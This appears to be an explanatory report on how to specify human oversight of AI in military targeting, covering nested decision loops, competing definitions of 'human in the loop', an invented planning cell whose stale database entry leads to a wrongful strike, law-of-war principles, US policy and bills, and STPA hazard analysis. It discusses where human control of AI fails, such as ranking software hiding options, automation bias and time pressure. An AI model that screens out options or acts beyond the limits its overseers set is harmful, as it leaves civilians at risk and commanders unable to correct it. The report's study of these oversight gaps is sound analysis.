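# Specifying Human Oversight Across Nested Decision Loops in Military AI Systems

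## Decision loops in military AI and the human's place in them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for possible targets, rank them, suggest a weapon for each and, in some weapons, steer the last part of an attack. Human oversight of such a system means deliberate monitoring by people who can intervene to reduce its risks. The usual shorthand, "a human in the loop", does not specify which loop. A single air strike depends on several, the fastest taking seconds and the slowest taking months.

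### Loops inside loops

A *decision loop* is a repeated cycle in which someone or something observes, decides, acts and observes the result. The best-known military account comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in the Korean War. Boyd divided the cycle into four steps, observe, orient, decide and act (the "OODA loop"), and held that a pilot who completed them faster than the opponent gained a decisive edge. Orienting means turning raw observations into a view of what is going on, such as whose aircraft that is and what its pilot is probably about to do. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces how Boyd came to treat orientation as the core of the loop and to look for advantage in disrupting the enemy's orientation as well as in speed.

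People usually draw the four steps as a circle. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd found the circle inadequate when he tried to sketch the loop for a last briefing in the early 1990s, and he went through many drafts. In his later thinking, orientation shapes observation, decision and action, and feedback from the world reshapes orientation. This matters for AI because much of what AI does in a headquarters is orientation. Raska places data fusion (merging reports from many sensors into one picture) and pattern recognition in that step, and decision aids and simulations in the decision step. A commander may keep the "decide" step entirely and still base each decision on a picture that software assembled.

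An air campaign needs a longer cycle than a pilot's. The *targeting cycle* is the military sequence that runs from setting objectives to assessing attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the American version into six phases. The commander first issues objectives and guidance, which cover priorities, permitted actions and who may approve targets. Staff then develop targets by studying how an enemy system works, picking out the parts whose loss would matter and ranking the candidates by priority. Next they work out which weapons or other means could produce the wanted effect. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out their missions, and assessors judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. The phases often overlap.

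The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes the second phase in more detail. Intelligence agencies vet a candidate target by checking the evidence and analysis behind it. Staff also validate it by asking whether it still matters to the enemy system and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. Validation is supposed to continue until the force strikes the target or drops it.

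The fifth phase contains a quicker cycle of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Crews and staff detect a possible target, confirm what and where it is, follow it, choose an option and get approval, strike, and take a first look at the result. If the sensors lose the target, the crews and staff go back to fixing its position and perhaps to searching for it. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may run the whole sequence by itself, but its crew cannot choose the aims. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's scheme, the first four phases produce the tasks and guidance for the quick cycle, including how much risk the commander will accept, and the results go on to the assessment phase. In the Air Force's account, feedback then returns to planning.

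In these *nested loops*, a slower outer loop sets the goals and limits for a faster inner loop, which sends its results back.

*4-D/RCS* (Albus, 1997) describes a control architecture for unmanned military ground vehicles, designed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and modelled on the chain of command. Each level takes goals and priorities from the level above and breaks them into smaller goals for the level below. Each level also filters and processes status reports as they travel upwards. The levels work on timescales from milliseconds to months. At the top, a human commander sets the rules of engagement (the orders on when, and against what, a force may use its weapons), and a vehicle must follow them even when it is out of radio contact.

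Nesting therefore gives people authority over a process much too fast for them to watch, but each level receives mostly summaries of what the level below is doing. Albus also restricted commands and status reports to exchanges between a superior and a subordinate, while other information may pass between any two units. An organisation chart therefore will not show how a fact about a target reached the person who relied on it.

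### Support software and autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. No definition is universally accepted, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out, but most writers cite the similar wording in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09. A *decision-support system* is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. Such systems may describe (flag the relevant reports), predict (forecast where a column of vehicles will go) or prescribe (nominate a target, propose a course of action), and many do more than one of these.

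*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) compares the two kinds of system across the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, where they carry out a general decision that people made in advance, such as a list of target types, by selecting the specific targets. Support software can appear almost anywhere in the cycle, from nominating targets to assessing damage, although its use for setting a campaign's overall goals is still mostly aspirational. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

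Which of the categories a system falls into can depend on its settings. Operators of the American Patriot air-defence missile can run it in a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage the selected target, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without a human decision. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the categories may have to depend on how a system is used. Anyone writing a requirement therefore needs to classify the configuration, because the same product can fall into either category.

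Support software may reduce how much a person decides, even though it seems the safer of the two because that person stands between its output and the weapon. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that such systems do not "make" decisions, but directly and often significantly influence them. For example, software that ranks targets affects which ones the user sees at all.

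In September 2025, a US Air Force experiment tested software that matches weapons to identified targets. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Each vendor therefore produced some 300 solutions per problem, at a rate of one every 0.6 seconds. Early findings put the software's error rate level with that of people, but nobody can compare 300 solutions by hand. Something has to cut them to a handful before a battle manager can choose, and the rule used to cut them largely determines the choice. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that AI agents displace human judgement from steps as early as data fusion.

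Human reviewers are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) counts it among the best-documented of the relevant biases and notes that it grows under pressure and stress, as in war. It weakens human review, the one safeguard between a false recommendation and a real attack. Eliminating it would not solve the ranking problem, because a reviewer without automation bias can reject a bad option on the screen but still cannot pick a better one that the software left off.

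### In, on and out of the loop

With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts unless a person watching it intervenes. With a human *out of the loop*, it acts without a person's approval or supervision. Bode defines the terms in much the same way for weapons, and adds that the person on the loop may have only a time-limited veto.

Many people in the field use these terms differently. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that develops the service's battle-management tools, told SIGNAL Media that a person in the loop takes part in creating the decision. When a person is on the loop, he said, the computer makes all the recommendations and does the triage, ranking and sequencing for a person "who will then just make some final decisions". By the common definition, this second arrangement is a human *in* the loop, because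 nothing happens until the person chooses.

The difference would matter a great deal in a contract. If a specification calls for "a human on the loop" and the officer on duty is called away, a system built to Ohlund's meaning would wait, while one built to the common meaning would go ahead. Still, Ohlund's distinction captures how much of the work the machine has finished before the person gets involved, which the common one misses.

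Other sources define these terms differently. *Warfare* (2026) equates "on the loop" with "semi-autonomous". It classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome interceptor as *out* of the loop, even though people may be able to oversee them, because no person can keep pace with the machine. Under Bode's definitions, the same weapons would be on the loop whenever an operator holds a veto. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card made with the defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, lists six positions, adding "over", "beside" and "after" the loop to the usual three. It defines "in the loop" as requiring human input at every stage, which is much stricter than one approval at the end.

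With the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, in service since 1991, the pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and works out the intercept. A human is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance, so "human in the loop" is ambiguous unless the writer names the loop. Bode worries that talk of loops draws attention to the end of a decision and away from earlier work such as preparing the data.

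Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor because it confuses a feedback loop with a decision process. A remotely controlled robot has a loop in which sensors send signals to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the motors, and the sensors register what changed. An engineer can extend that loop to pass through a person. A system that gathers data from many places and delivers a recommendation has no such return path, since the outcome does not normally go back to each source. The everyday sense of the phrase adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually with no expectation that they will act. A supplier can therefore use "human in the loop" to reassure people even when the human has no effect on the result.

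Wilson and colleagues write about AI decision systems in general, and their complaint applies only in part to targeting, because the targeting cycle does return information through assessment. But assessment can come much later than the strike, and it may go to people other than those who approved it. An officer who approves an engagement and never learns what the weapon hit has made a decision without being part of any loop. The word "loop" is useful when a writer can specify what information returns, who receives it, and how soon.

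### A strike-planning cell with five loops

The cell described here is an invented headquarters team that uses ranking software to help plan air strikes. Its work runs in five loops, and all figures are illustrative.

| Loop | Usual period | What happens | Limits from outside | Results sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapon guidance | Seconds | The weapon compares its position with the aim point and corrects its course | The approved target and aim point | Flight data, place of impact |
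| 2. Engagement approval | Minutes | An officer approves, rejects or delays a strike | The current plan and the rules of engagement | The decision and the reason for it |
| 3. Planning | Minutes to hours | Software ranks options, and planners choose among them | The target database and the score an option needs to appear | Options taken and refused, strike reports |
| 4. Target development and upkeep of the target database | Days to months | Analysts add, check, correct and remove entries | Rules on evidence and on how often to recheck it | Corrected entries, errors found |
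| 5. Rules, thresholds and model versions | Weeks to months | Commanders, lawyers and engineers set the rules, the cut-off scores and the version of the software in use | Law and national policy | Effects of each change on the other four |

The periods of loops 4 and 5 overlap, since a commander in a hurry could change a threshold in an afternoon. Loop 5 is the outermost because it sets limits for the other loops.

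Suppose the database holds 400 entries one morning. The threshold set in loop 5 removes all but 60. The software ranks the 60 and displays ten, a planner sends three of the ten forward, and the approving officer has four minutes for each. Software and settings excluded the other 390 before anyone saw them, probably correctly in most cases, but the officer in loop 2 cannot tell whether those exclusions were correct.

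Suppose that one of the three is a warehouse listed as an ammunition store. The army that used it moved out five months ago, and no analyst has looked at the entry for eight months. The software scores it highly because the entry describes an ammunition store. The officer checks the coordinates against the entry and the strike against the rules, finds no problem and approves it. The weapon lands within two metres of its aim point. Loops 1, 2 and 3 have all worked as designed, and loop 2 had a human in it by the common definition, since the strike could not go ahead until the officer approved it. The mistake is in loop 4, where analysts had five months to find it. An entry there remains until someone removes it, the same default as with a human on the loop, but no one was monitoring this entry during those five months.

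## Whether every AI-supported decision needs a human

An officer approved the strike on the empty warehouse, so a human took part in that decision. People make at least three different claims when they say that a human takes part in *every* decision, so whether that was true of this strike depends on which claim they mean. *Output approval*, the most literal, requires a person to approve every machine output before anyone or anything acts on it. *Bounded operation* is looser and requires every output to fall within bounds, which are limits of place, time, target type and risk that people set before a loop runs. *Attack judgement* concerns only force and requires every use of it to rest on a person's judgement about that attack.

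A system can meet one of these and fail another. A missile that searches for and attacks warships within a defined area of sea for one hour operates within bounds, although nobody approves its choice of ship. The warehouse strike was also within bounds, and the officer did form a judgement about it, but based that judgement on an entry that no analyst had looked at for eight months.

### Counting the outputs

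Suppose the planning cell's software rescores all 400 database entries every ten minutes as reports arrive, then ranks the 60 that pass the threshold. Each refresh produces 460 outputs, so the 72 refreshes in a twelve-hour shift produce 33,120. At the approving officer's rate of four minutes each, checking them all would take 2,208 hours, or 184 officers working the whole shift. Checking each for five seconds would still take 46 hours, and five seconds is too short to tell whether an army has moved out of a building.

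Weapon guidance produces fewer outputs but leaves even less time for a human to approve them. If a weapon corrects its course once a second during a forty-second flight, a four-minute review of one correction would take six times as long as the flight.

The three strikes in the same shift need twelve minutes of the officer's time. In this cell, a person can easily look at each attack but cannot approve every AI output. A supplier given the requirement "a human shall approve every AI output" will have to break it or reinterpret it, most likely by counting only the outputs that appear on a screen. The requirement would then not cover the 390 entries that never reach the officer.

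### What the law of war requires people to judge

The law of war has no rule about loops. It has rules about attacks, and three principles do most of the work in targeting.

*Distinction* requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military targets, at all times. An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* traces the rule to Articles 48 and 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the three principles and interprets some details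 differently. Commanders must limit civilian casualties as far as feasible whatever technology they use, as ABC 17 News notes, and military lawyers advise them on this duty.

Software can help with much of this, for example by estimating a blast radius or counting the people who live within it. It cannot calculate whether twelve expected deaths are "excessive" relative to the advantage of destroying one ammunition store, because there is no agreed formula for weighing one against the other. Somebody has to decide, and the Protocol places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

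One of those duties bears directly on ranking software. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the Protocol requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. If the threshold left an officer with three options and removed a fourth, on an empty road outside town, the officer cannot make the required comparison and has no way of knowing that the fourth option existed.

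The law therefore gives no support to output approval but fairly strong support to attack judgement. Bounded operation is enough only where a judgement made beforehand will hold for everything inside the bounds. Such a judgement may hold for warships in a closed stretch of sea but rarely does for cars in a city.

The specification also has to define "attack". Lawyers disagree about whether forty drones sent against one column of vehicles make up one attack or forty, so a requirement for "human judgement on each attack" could mean one judgement or forty. The definition has to say whether the requirement applies to each target, each weapon, or each operation within a stated place and period.

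### A person for each attack

The Red Cross has urged states since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the others in place, duration and scale so that a person can exercise judgement about a specific attack. Many states that want a treaty take a similar position. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter urging Congress to require a human operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The condition about time and information matters as much as the approval, and the warehouse officer could not have met it with four minutes and a stale entry.

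One argument for this position comes from legal duties. Another is that a person should weigh each killing and be able to answer for it. Soldiers make a third argument, based on what close combat is like.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The fire hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it.

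The story fits awkwardly with an argument for human judgement, since a well-informed human got it wrong. Ramos admits this, and thinks that software which compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos argues only that in close ground combat a person should make the decision with a machine informing it, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and telling which requires inferring the child's intent. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them.

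Ramos also argues that AI *cannot* make such inferences, however much data it has. This claim is weaker, because whether software reads a street worse than an exhausted platoon leader is a question for tests, and the answer may change from year to year. The legal and moral arguments would still apply to a machine that made fewer mistakes than people, although its critics would then have to explain why the extra human mistakes were worth accepting.

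### Control through limits set earlier

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes nearly the opposite view in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Santoro argues that a last-moment override is the least reliable safeguard in combat, because time is short, information is poor and the results are often irreversible.

In the essay's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and little else is known. Soldiers who see a white van rely on cues such as how it moves and whether it is near known threats. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on intuition under stress, an override based on that intuition is a poor reason to kill anyone.

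Either way, someone must weigh missed threats against harm to civilians, since a rule that catches more hostile vans also catches more harmless ones. Santoro wants commanders to set that trade-off in advance, as they already do through doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is drifting or failing, rather than second-guess individual decisions.

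The warehouse example supports this argument. A more careful officer would probably have approved the strike too, because nothing in the entry looked wrong. A rule that blocked any entry that hadn't been checked for 90 days would have stopped the strike without needing anyone's attention that day.

An invented example shows a problem with this argument. Suppose a model flags 90% of hostile vans and 5% of harmless ones. In a dangerous district, 100 of every 1,000 vans are hostile, so the model flags 90 hostile vans and 45 harmless ones, and two-thirds of its flags are right. In a quiet district, only 10 of every 1,000 vans are hostile. With the same threshold, the model flags 9 hostile vans and about 50 harmless ones, so only roughly 15% of its flags are right. If troops fired at every flagged van, a, trade-off that looked tolerable in the dangerous district would lead them to hit more than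 five harmless vans for each hostile one in the quiet district.

Limits set in advance are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, and somebody nearby has to notice when those assumptions fail. Santoro's monitors might, but a monitor who looks for patterns can't find one until several strikes have gone wrong.

Critics object that combat is too varied for any set of training data. Santoro answers that if a situation is too strange for a well-trained model, one person under extreme pressure is unlikely to handle it better. This is a good answer when the person sees only what the system sees, which is the case Santoro has in mind, but a poor one when the person can learn more, for instance by calling the unit across the street.

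Early tests of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, suggest how such knowledge can help. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The software has surely improved since then, but an operator who knew about the snow result and could see snow falling had a reason for doubt that the model's own score might not have reflected. An override is useful when the operator has separate information, and a specification can state what that information must be.

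### Speed as a reason to remove approval

Some threats arrive too fast for a person to approve each response. If twenty missiles approach a ship together, the crew has seconds, and will probably lose the ship if the defense system waits for a person to confirm each interception. Advocates of speed apply the same reasoning to attack, arguing that a force that pauses for approval will lose to one that does not. According to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that AI gives an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles". Software may save that time in other steps, however, so a speed advantage alone does not justify removing human approval.

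*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of time scarcity. Scarcity is *inherent* when the threat sets the deadline, as with an incoming missile. It is *induced* when superiors press people to keep pace with the machine, and the paper puts Israeli targeting in Gaza, as reported in the press, in this category.

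Much of the time pressure in offensive targeting seems self-imposed. Buildings do not move, so a strike on one can usually wait. Review is also possible at a fast pace if enough people do it. According to Just Security, the US military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times what it could process before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers can work in parallel. Spending twenty minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, which is about 14 desks staffed around the clock by 42 people in eight-hour shifts. Those people would need training and access to the evidence, and some targets would need much longer than twenty minutes, but a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably find 42 reviewers.

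Even where the shortage of time is inherent, faster detection may not give leaders more time to decide. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and some planners hope that AI will give leaders more time to think by detecting launches sooner. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. High accuracy in tests does not rule out a rare false alarm, image-recognition research has found errors that no person would make, and the reasoning behind an alert may be opaque. Leaders would therefore have to check the alert before acting on it. If the software saves three minutes and the check takes five, they have two minutes less to decide. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements, so this is a caution and not a finding, but anyone who proposes such a system should have to show how much time it saves and how long the check takes.

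The related claim that faster analysis makes attacks more precise and more lawful also lacks support. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes a gap between the promises made for decision-support systems and what happens in practice.

### Extending human control to decision support

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It has no agreed definition, but most people who use it mean that a person has the understanding, time and power to affect an attack, and does more than press a button. Amoroso and colleagues argue that it should also apply to decision-support systems, where a person already formally makes the decision.

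Amoroso and colleagues argue that formal authority weakens under time pressure, partly because of automation bias and partly because of other psychological effects. People tend to treat the information in front of them as complete, so they overlook whatever is missing from a list of targets on a screen. Their later judgements also stay close to the first suggestion. Officers have a further reason to accept the software's recommendations, because they are personally blamed if they override it and are wrong, but can point to the AI if they accept a bad recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want systems designed around the people who use them, responsibility clearly divided within the command, and training against automation bias, preferably under a treaty and otherwise in national doctrine.

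Witnesses before a US congressional panel also warned on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The hearing record includes the ICRC's views on military AI and a New York Times report from August about a drone that killed three Ukrainians while AI alone guided it. Recent events gave the subject some urgency, including a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though nobody has publicly attributed that strike to an AI error.

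The obvious objection is that the extension has no natural limit, since weather forecasts and maps influence attacks too. If every output of every program that shapes a decision needs meaningful human control, the cell will need 184 officers again. The extension is workable only if there is some way to tell which outputs matter enough to require that control.

### What US policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

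This sentence requires that a weapon be designed to *allow* judgement. People often take it for a human-in-the-loop rule, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the original 2012 directive contained no such requirement, and Santoro reads the 2023 version the same way. Santoro argues that this flexibility means commanders may exercise the judgement earlier, by setting limits. Someone who wants a person to judge each attack can also read the wording as support.

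The directive sets more exact bounds on engagements. A weapon must complete them within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they engage equipment, not people. The directive thus makes allowance for speed where the deadline is inherent. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules because, according to DefenseScoop (2026), it has said little about which weapons have gone through review.

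The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it mostly does not cover decision support. In the planning cell, it would apply to a weapon that selects its own targets but not to the software that ranked the warehouse. The law of war still applies to any strike that follows.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells agencies to speed up their use of AI for national security and to remove unnecessary barriers. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so anyone who cites the directive in a contract should give the date of the text and check for a later one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s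 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

Despite its emphasis on speed, the June order requires AI systems to be "controllable". It defines this as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop would satisfy this definition, which does not require approval before an attack.

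### Bills before Congress

The most developed proposal is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify part of what that requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. Liang calls the draft's path through the full Congress uncertain.

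The House committee's version is less detailed on weapons but covers more of decision support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would have the Pentagon set guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The text lists planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage, so the guidelines would cover the software in the cell's planning loop. The phrase "materially influence" would also answer the objection about weather forecasts if "materially" were defined.

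Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, on 17 July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes its aim as making sure that humans take the final decision on lethal force. But the passage that Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) quotes calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" might make oversight enough by itself, and a person who watches and can intervene provides oversight without taking any final decision.

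Several senators have introduced their own bills, which Just Security compares. Adam Schiff's would require operators to assess whether AI outputs comply with the law. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for review. Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained operators. None of the bills fully defines meaningful human control or settles how much time and information a reviewer needs, and they offer little guidance on where in the process human judgement matters most. Even if Congress passes all the bills, whoever writes the specification will have to decide these points.

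### Nuclear weapons and the UN talks

Governments come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. Amoroso and colleagues observe that the major nuclear powers seem to converge on having humans decide whether to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to be used to help choose nuclear targets, which Gillibrand's bill would ban.

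These promises protect the final decision much more than the warning that prompts it. American policy used to go further. Guidance issued alongside Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from removing the human from the loop for actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision, as well as carrying it out. The June 2026 order cancelled that memorandum "and associated guidance". The cancellation does not authorise a machine to launch nuclear weapons, and a classified annex to the order may address the same actions. But a president could satisfy the Senate's wording by deciding personally, within minutes, based on an alert that no person had checked.

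International rules for other weapons are at an early stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules, and the United States has generally preferred nonbinding commitments. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so they probably won't cover software that only recommends targets.

Allies currently have no common wording for human control. A count on The Cove, an Australian Army site, found three official formulations among Australia's coalition partners, so a system built for one ally's wording may need changes before another can use it.

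### A test for sorting decisions

Nobody can approve every output, so a specification has to say which ones need approval. Its writer can settle most cases by asking four questions, and should ask them about each *kind* of decision in each loop.

Some decisions require a legal or moral judgement, such as whether a building is still a military target or whether expected deaths are excessive. A person must make that judgement, either about the individual case or beforehand about a class of cases so uniform that the same answer holds for all of them. A course correction towards an aim point that a person has approved requires no such judgement.

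The harder it is to undo a decision before it does harm, the more checking it needs beforehand. A wrong ranking lasts only until the next refresh. A weapon in flight may have an abort command, and if it does, the specification's writer should find out how late the command still works.

Thresholds and rankings narrow later choices because they determine what everyone can see afterwards. They are easy to reverse and don't need approval case by case, but a person should approve the rule behind them and regularly inspect a sample of what it removed.

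A person can add something to a decision only with minutes to consider it and some information or authority that the system lacks. If time is short because of a target quota or a small staff, the remedy is to change the quota or the staffing. If the threat leaves too little time, people have to make the judgments in advance.

The table applies the questions to the planning cell, with a ship's missile defence added for contrast.

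| Decision | Legal or moral judgement? | Can be undone? | Narrows later choices? | Time to add something? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a weapon's course | No | Rarely | No | No | Bounds set before launch |
| Dropping 340 entries below the threshold | Sometimes, as when it removes a safer target | Yes | Yes | For the rule, not for each entry | A person approves the rule and samples the removals |
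| Keeping an old entry in the database | Yes | Yes, until a strike | Yes | Yes, often months | A person rechecks it by a fixed date |
| Striking the warehouse | Yes | No | No | Yes | A person judges this attack with current evidence |
| Intercepting a missile aimed at a ship | Yes, but people can make it beforehand | No | No | Seldom | Narrow bounds and a supervisor who can stop the system |

The database entry is easy to miss because keeping it does not look like a decision. But as long as it remains, everyone who relies on it is also relying on a legal conclusion that the building is a military target.

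The hardest decisions need a judgement about the particular case, cannot be undone and leave no time. Missile defence at sea usually avoids this combination, because people can decide beforehand what counts as an incoming missile and keep civilian aircraft out of the bounds. But when a weapon searches a town for armed men, limits on where and how long it operates cannot determine whether a figure in a window is about to fire or is hanging out laundry, in Ramos's example. If no person can stay in contact with such a weapon long enough to judge what it has found, the force should not send it.

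## Mapping the nested loops

The warehouse strike went wrong in loop 4, where nobody had anything to approve. To find such places in advance, the writer of a specification needs to map the loops before deciding where to put people. The most developed method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It covers accidents in which a part breaks and accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts together do harm. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as a problem of control. Someone or something has to keep the system within limits, and the analyst looks for ways that control could fail.

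American defence organisations already apply STPA to AI. Bowers and Thomas (2024) report that the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron used it before July 2023, when machine-learning agents trained in simulation first flew an uncrewed aircraft of the largest class. A Pentagon-sponsored webinar, DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), names it as a technique for evaluating AI systems. A contractor is therefore likely to have heard of the method, though its adoption doesn't prove that it works.

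The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the ways each command could be unsafe, and traces the causes.

### Losses and hazards

A *loss* is an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. For the planning cell, losses include civilian deaths, friendly troop deaths and mission failure. Mission failure is included because otherwise a cell that never approved a strike would count as perfectly safe.

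A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind but can control whether radioactive material gets out. In the warehouse case, the hazard is the force directing a weapon at a place that is not a military target at that moment. The cell cannot control whether families have moved into the building since the army left.

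Beginners tend to write down causes instead of hazards, such as "the database is out of date" or "the officer trusts the software too much". Naming a cause this early limits the search to that cause. Leveson and Thomas also advise listing about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", because it hides the condition that the designers need to prevent.

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out. For example, the force must not direct a weapon at a place that is not a military target. If that constraint fails and the weapon is in flight, a second constraint applies, which is that someone must detect the mistake and divert or abort the weapon.

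### Drawing the control structure

A *control structure* is a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Each box has authority over the boxes below it, and horizontal arrows carry information between boxes that do not command each other. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys or that the message is true. Its label should give the content, such as "date of last check", because a label like "status" is too vague.

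Ranked by speed, the target database sits outside planning because it changes more slowly and limits which targets the planners can choose. But the analysts who keep the database have no authority over the planners, so the control-structure diagram arranges them differently. The commanders, lawyers and engineers of loop 5 are at the top. The analysts, the planners and the approving officer are side by side below them, and only the officer has a weapon underneath. Database entries pass sideways from the analysts to the planners and then to the officer. An entry restricts the planners and the officer as firmly as an order would, but because nobody has given an order, nobody is waiting for a report on the outcome.

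For each controller, the analyst writes down its responsibility, then the information it needs to carry that out, and finally the feedback that would provide that information. Leveson and Thomas show this sequence with an aircraft's braking computer. The computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it has to detect skids, which requires the wheel speeds. An analyst who began with the available sensors might never notice that one was missing. The table applies this sequence to the cell, and its last column lists what each controller actually receives.

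| Controller | Responsibility | What it has to know | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon guidance (loop 1) | Steer to the approved aim point | Its own position and the aim point's | Position readings throughout the flight |
| Approving officer (loop 2) | Approve lawful strikes that fit the plan | What the building is used for now, and who is near it | The entry's description and coordinates; later, the place of impact |
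| Planners with ranking software (loop 3) | Send forward the best options | Which targets still matter, and what the ranking left out | Ten options on a screen; strike reports |
| Database analysts (loop 4) | Keep every entry true | Which buildings have changed use | New intelligence reports; errors that someone else reports |
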